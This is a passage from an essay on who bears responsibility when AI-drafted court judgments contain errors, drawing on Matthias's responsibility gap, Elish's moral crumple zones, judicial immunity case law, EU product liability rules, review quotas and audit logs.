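Matthias considered this kind of arrangement in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, where an expert would check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He called this the "trivial solution" and thought it wouldn't work, because the software was meant for places with no expert, and nobody would need the machine if every one came with an expert to control it. Courts do have an expert, but his objection still partly applies, because a judge who checks everything gives up much of the time the tool was meant to save. If the court then cuts her time so far that she can't check the drafts, her review is only nominal.

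He also thought an operator can't supervise a machine that has more information than the operator does, such as a car's navigation computer. An AI summary of a 5,000-page transcript comes close to this situation, because a judge who hasn't read the transcript has little control over what the summary leaves out.

Even then, somebody decided to use the tool on a record that nobody would read. Matthias argues that statistics can't settle the question of responsibility, because even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, that guarantees nothing about a particular lift. His argument applies to a single error but not to the decision to use the machine. Administrators who introduce a tool knowing that 4% of its drafts are seriously wrong can't tell which cases will suffer, but they know some will, and they chose the conditions that produce the errors.

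A few errors would remain. Even if the court had tested the tool properly, the digit might be so blurred that a careful judge and a second reader both take it for a 1. Nobody is to blame for that, just as nobody was when careful judges misread documents before AI. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem. Matthias himself notes that when an accident is no one's fault, society shares the cost, for example through taxes and insurance. Sharing the cost this way would repay the man even though no one is at fault.

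### Elish's moral crumple zone

Matthias feared that blaming people for what machines do would be unjust because nobody had control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who gets the blame in practice. It assumes that designers, managers, operators and software share control of an automated system. After an accident, however, the press and official reports focus on the operator closest to it, who often had too little information, time or power to prevent it. The operator absorbs blame that belongs partly to others, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, but this protects the technology's reputation rather than the person using it.

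Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank. Managers had also failed to fix a recurring problem with clogged filters and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

The second is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. They had just over four minutes to respond. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor but had not yet done so on this plane. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly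 if it gives the pilot a set time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, officially only the pilot can have failed.

A supplier could protect a drafting tool in the same way. If the contract requires a judge to review every draft, the supplier can blame the judge's review for any error that reaches a judgment, even if the tool often misreads dates.

A judge who could have read the file doesn't fit the pattern of blaming the nearest human for lack of a better candidate. She had the account statement, which showed the answer, and no emergency kept her from reading it. She could also have refused to sign. The Air France pilots had no such document and no time to read one.

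The pattern fits a judge once someone else takes away the information, time or freedom she needs. A judge whose screen shows the draft without the scan resembles the operators at Three Mile Island. A judge with 27 seconds per file has the documents but too little time to use them. The pattern may fit court staff even better, because they have less power than a judge. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a clerk and an intern used the AI tools in the two federal cases in which judges withdrew faulty rulings. The judges had signed those rulings. In Los Angeles, a research attorney with four minutes per debt file would be the obvious person to blame for a missed date, but the attorney doesn't set the caseload or design the software.

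Elish doesn't claim that every automated system creates a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and its technicians could not see that anything was wrong. Blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because months of inquiry came before the publicity. Her article is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. A judge may take all the public criticism for an AI error without being liable to the injured party.

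### What each party can face

| Party | Available consequence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Reversal, discipline | Immunity from damages; ordinary legal error is rarely misconduct |
| Clerk or court attorney | Reprimand, dismissal | Does nothing for the injured party |
| Court administration | Audit, questions from a judicial council or legislature | Litigants seldom see its decisions |
| Supplier | Contract claim, product liability | The injured party has no contract; many losses fall outside product law |
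| State | Compensation | National law is often narrow |

Reversal helps the person who lost wrongly, but has little effect on the judge beyond embarrassment. In the United States, a losing party can't sue a judge for damages over a judicial act unless the judge clearly had no jurisdiction. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this immunity to an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter without holding a hearing or appointing anyone to represent the girl. Signing a debt judgment without reading it is far less grave, but just as clearly a judicial act. The rule exists because every case has a loser, and judges who feared lawsuits might favour whichever party was more likely to sue.

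Judicial immunity covers only judicial acts. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused absolute immunity to a judge who had dismissed a probation officer, because the dismissal was an administrative act. A presiding judge who chooses drafting software for a whole court may therefore have less protection for that choice than for any judgment written with the software, though other defences might apply.

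Disciplinary bodies can reprimand or suspend a judge, or start the removal process, but they look for misconduct, not mistakes. The Arizona Commission on Judicial Conduct (2026) cannot overturn or amend a ruling and requires clear and convincing evidence before it acts. Its *Disposition of Complaint 25-606* (2026) dismissed a complaint that a justice of the peace had failed to follow the law in a civil case. According to a commentary on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the person who complains bears the whole burden of proof. The man in the debt claim would have to show that the judge never opened his file, and he has no way to find out. According to Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*, law professors thought two federal judges were unlikely to face discipline, before the judges had confirmed that their staff used AI.

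Disciplinary proceedings are better suited to habits than to single errors, so a docket showing 1,000 default judgments signed in a day would matter more there than in an individual appeal.

A court can dismiss a clerk who ticks "checked" on an AI draft without checking it. That is fair if she had the time to check and knew what the tick meant. It is unfair if the court told her to use the tool but never told her where it fails. Dismissing her may also lead her colleagues to hide their use of AI. Many American courts extend the judge's immunity to clerks who help with judicial work, so someone harmed by the decision would probably get no damages from her either.

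Administrators decide which tool a court buys, what the reviewer's screen shows and how many files each reviewer receives, but they are not named on the judgment. New York shifts the testing of AI onto its users, which Williams calls a "misallocation". New York's advisory committee is made up of judges, administrators, lawyers and academics who serve alongside their regular work. It can issue guidance but isn't equipped to produce evidence. At least one judge has improvised reliability tests in the middle of a case. A state bar committee doubted whether lawyers can supervise a tool they don't understand, but still told them to vet it.

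The contract between a court and its supplier determines which of them bears a loss. CEPEJ recommends that contracts state clearly who is liable for data breaches and system failures. But the man isn't a party to the contract, and suppliers commonly cap their liability. If a fault causes 1,200 wrong judgments of $4,800 each, $5.76 million in all, and the contract caps liability at an annual fee of $500,000, the supplier would pay the court at most about $417 per judgment.

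A supplier might try to claim the same immunity as the court. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the US Supreme Court refused absolute immunity to court reporters, who record what people say in court, because they don't exercise the kind of judgment that the immunity protects. To avoid the same result, a supplier would have to argue that its program does part of the judging, which courts that use such programs deny.

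Product liability law lets injured people sue a manufacturer they have no contract with. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a European defendant in the man's position could not use it to recover money taken from his wages.

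The directive might help someone whom a court wrongly detained after a faulty draft, if the detention caused a medically recognised psychological illness. The supplier would reply that the judge's signature caused the detention, but under the directive a third party's contribution doesn't in itself reduce the manufacturer's liability.

That leaves the state, which CEPEJ wants to take responsibility for harm from judicial errors or failures of generative AI, without using the system's autonomy or complexity as an excuse. The state would then pay without anyone first having to settle who was to blame. But CEPEJ adds that liability should follow existing principles, which can make compensation hard to get. In Germany, the state pays for a wrongful judgment only if the judge's breach of duty was a crime. Since the Court of Justice's 2003 *Köbler* ruling, an EU member state must compensate people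 harmed when a court of last instance breaches EU law, but only if the breach is manifest. A misread date in a small claim would seldom qualify under either rule.

A legislature could instead create a modest fund to compensate people harmed by errors in AI-drafted judgments. Suppose 1,200 people a year each lose $300 in bank charges and similar costs that the company doesn't refund. Adding $12 to the filing fee for 30,000 claims a year would cover these losses, and the companies that benefit from faster judgments would pay it. Like every other remedy, the fund would help people only if somebody discovers the errors in their cases.

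### A compulsory tool and a quota

The signature rule faces its hardest case when administrators set the conditions of review. A court might require its judges to use a drafting tool and expect each to finish 150 default judgments in a 7.5-hour day, which leaves three minutes per file. If a proper review takes ten minutes, a judge can review only 45 files properly in a day, leaving 105 without a proper review. If 4% of drafts contain a serious error, about four of those 105 will have one.

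She can't owe the parties 150 proper reviews in a day, because nobody can do that many, but she can choose how to use her time. A quick look at the account statement protects the man better than three minutes spent improving the prose. If she doesn't have time to check the decisive facts in a file, she should leave it undecided. When she signs, she adopts the findings as her own, and she can't truthfully do that for findings she hasn't tested, whatever her quota.

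She also has a duty to warn the institution. If she writes to the presiding judge that three minutes is too short and the administration keeps the quota, the people who kept it bear most of the blame for errors she couldn't catch in that time. She shares the blame if she signs everything for two years and says nothing, because she knew about the problem and the parties did not.

Unsigned files pile up, and delay harms people too. A judge who falls behind may also lose a promotion. In an undefended debt claim, though, delay mostly makes the company wait, whereas a wrong judgment can cost the defendant part of his wages. Delay does more harm when someone is in custody waiting for a decision, so the judge should take that file first and let the debt claims wait, which again means missing the quota.

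The institution has more responsibility than the judge because it has more control. It should measure how long a proper review takes before setting any target, disclose every fault it knows about, and protect judges who report that they lack time. CEPEJ says that courts should neither make judges use AI output nor pressure them to follow it, so a compulsory tool with a quota conflicts with its guidelines.

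Administrators also have a duty that no individual judge can perform. When the man proves that the software read 2020 as 2021, the judge can correct his case, but only the court as a whole can find the other claims that the same version processed, check their dates and write to the people affected.

### Records that would show who was at fault

To assign blame fairly, an investigator needs to know what happened between the upload of the file and the signature. Useful records would include:

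- the instructions given to the model, its version and the pages it received;
- each version of the draft, with the time and author of every edit;
- the documents that each reviewer opened, and for how long;
- the number of files each reviewer had that day;
- reports of faults, with the dates on which the court and the supplier learned of them.

CEPEJ recommends full traceability and refers to an international standard for logging inputs, model decisions, errors and user interactions. AllahRakha, Al Fatih and colleagues (2026) also recommend that courts keep AI transparency logs.

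Blame for the error in the debt claim depends on facts that the signed judgment doesn't show. The judge is mainly to blame if the records show that she had 12 files that day, spent 20 seconds on this one and never opened the account statement. If she had 150 files and her screen didn't show the scan, the administration is mainly to blame. Most of the blame is the supplier's if three courts had already told it about the same misreading and it had warned no one.

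Records made at the time are also more reliable than later accounts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces a New York case in which a magistrate judge ordered a lawyer to describe in detail how she drafted two memoranda with invented citations. She described her "typical" process, which included checking every citation by hand. The court found this obviously false, since a single check would have exposed the fakes. It fined her $2,500 but never learned where the citations came from.

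A losing party normally can't ask a judge such questions, and the records would reveal much of what that protection is meant to keep private. A judge's instructions to a model may show that she at first leaned the other way. Review times would let a presiding judge rank colleagues by speed. If a ministry ran the court's computers, it could read a judge's unfinished thoughts about its own arguments in a tax case.

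Destroying the records would protect the judge's privacy but leave the blame with whoever signed the decision, the outcome Elish warns about. Courts could instead keep the records and treat their contents separately from the circumstances of the review. An appeal court that asked for the log would see only what time the draft arrived, which pages the judge opened and how many files she had. The instructions and early drafts would stay sealed unless an independent judge, reading them in private, found evidence of misconduct. Administrators would receive workload figures for the whole court, without names. Even this limited disclosure would reveal something about how a judge works, and some judges will reasonably object.

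Courts would also have to decide how long to keep the records. CEPEJ wants contracts to require suppliers to destroy data after a set period, which protects the parties' privacy but can also destroy evidence. In California, a creditor can enforce a money judgment for ten years. If the supplier deletes its logs after one year and the company first takes money from the man's wages in the fourth year, he can still prove the date of his last payment, but nobody will be able to find out why the court got it wrong.
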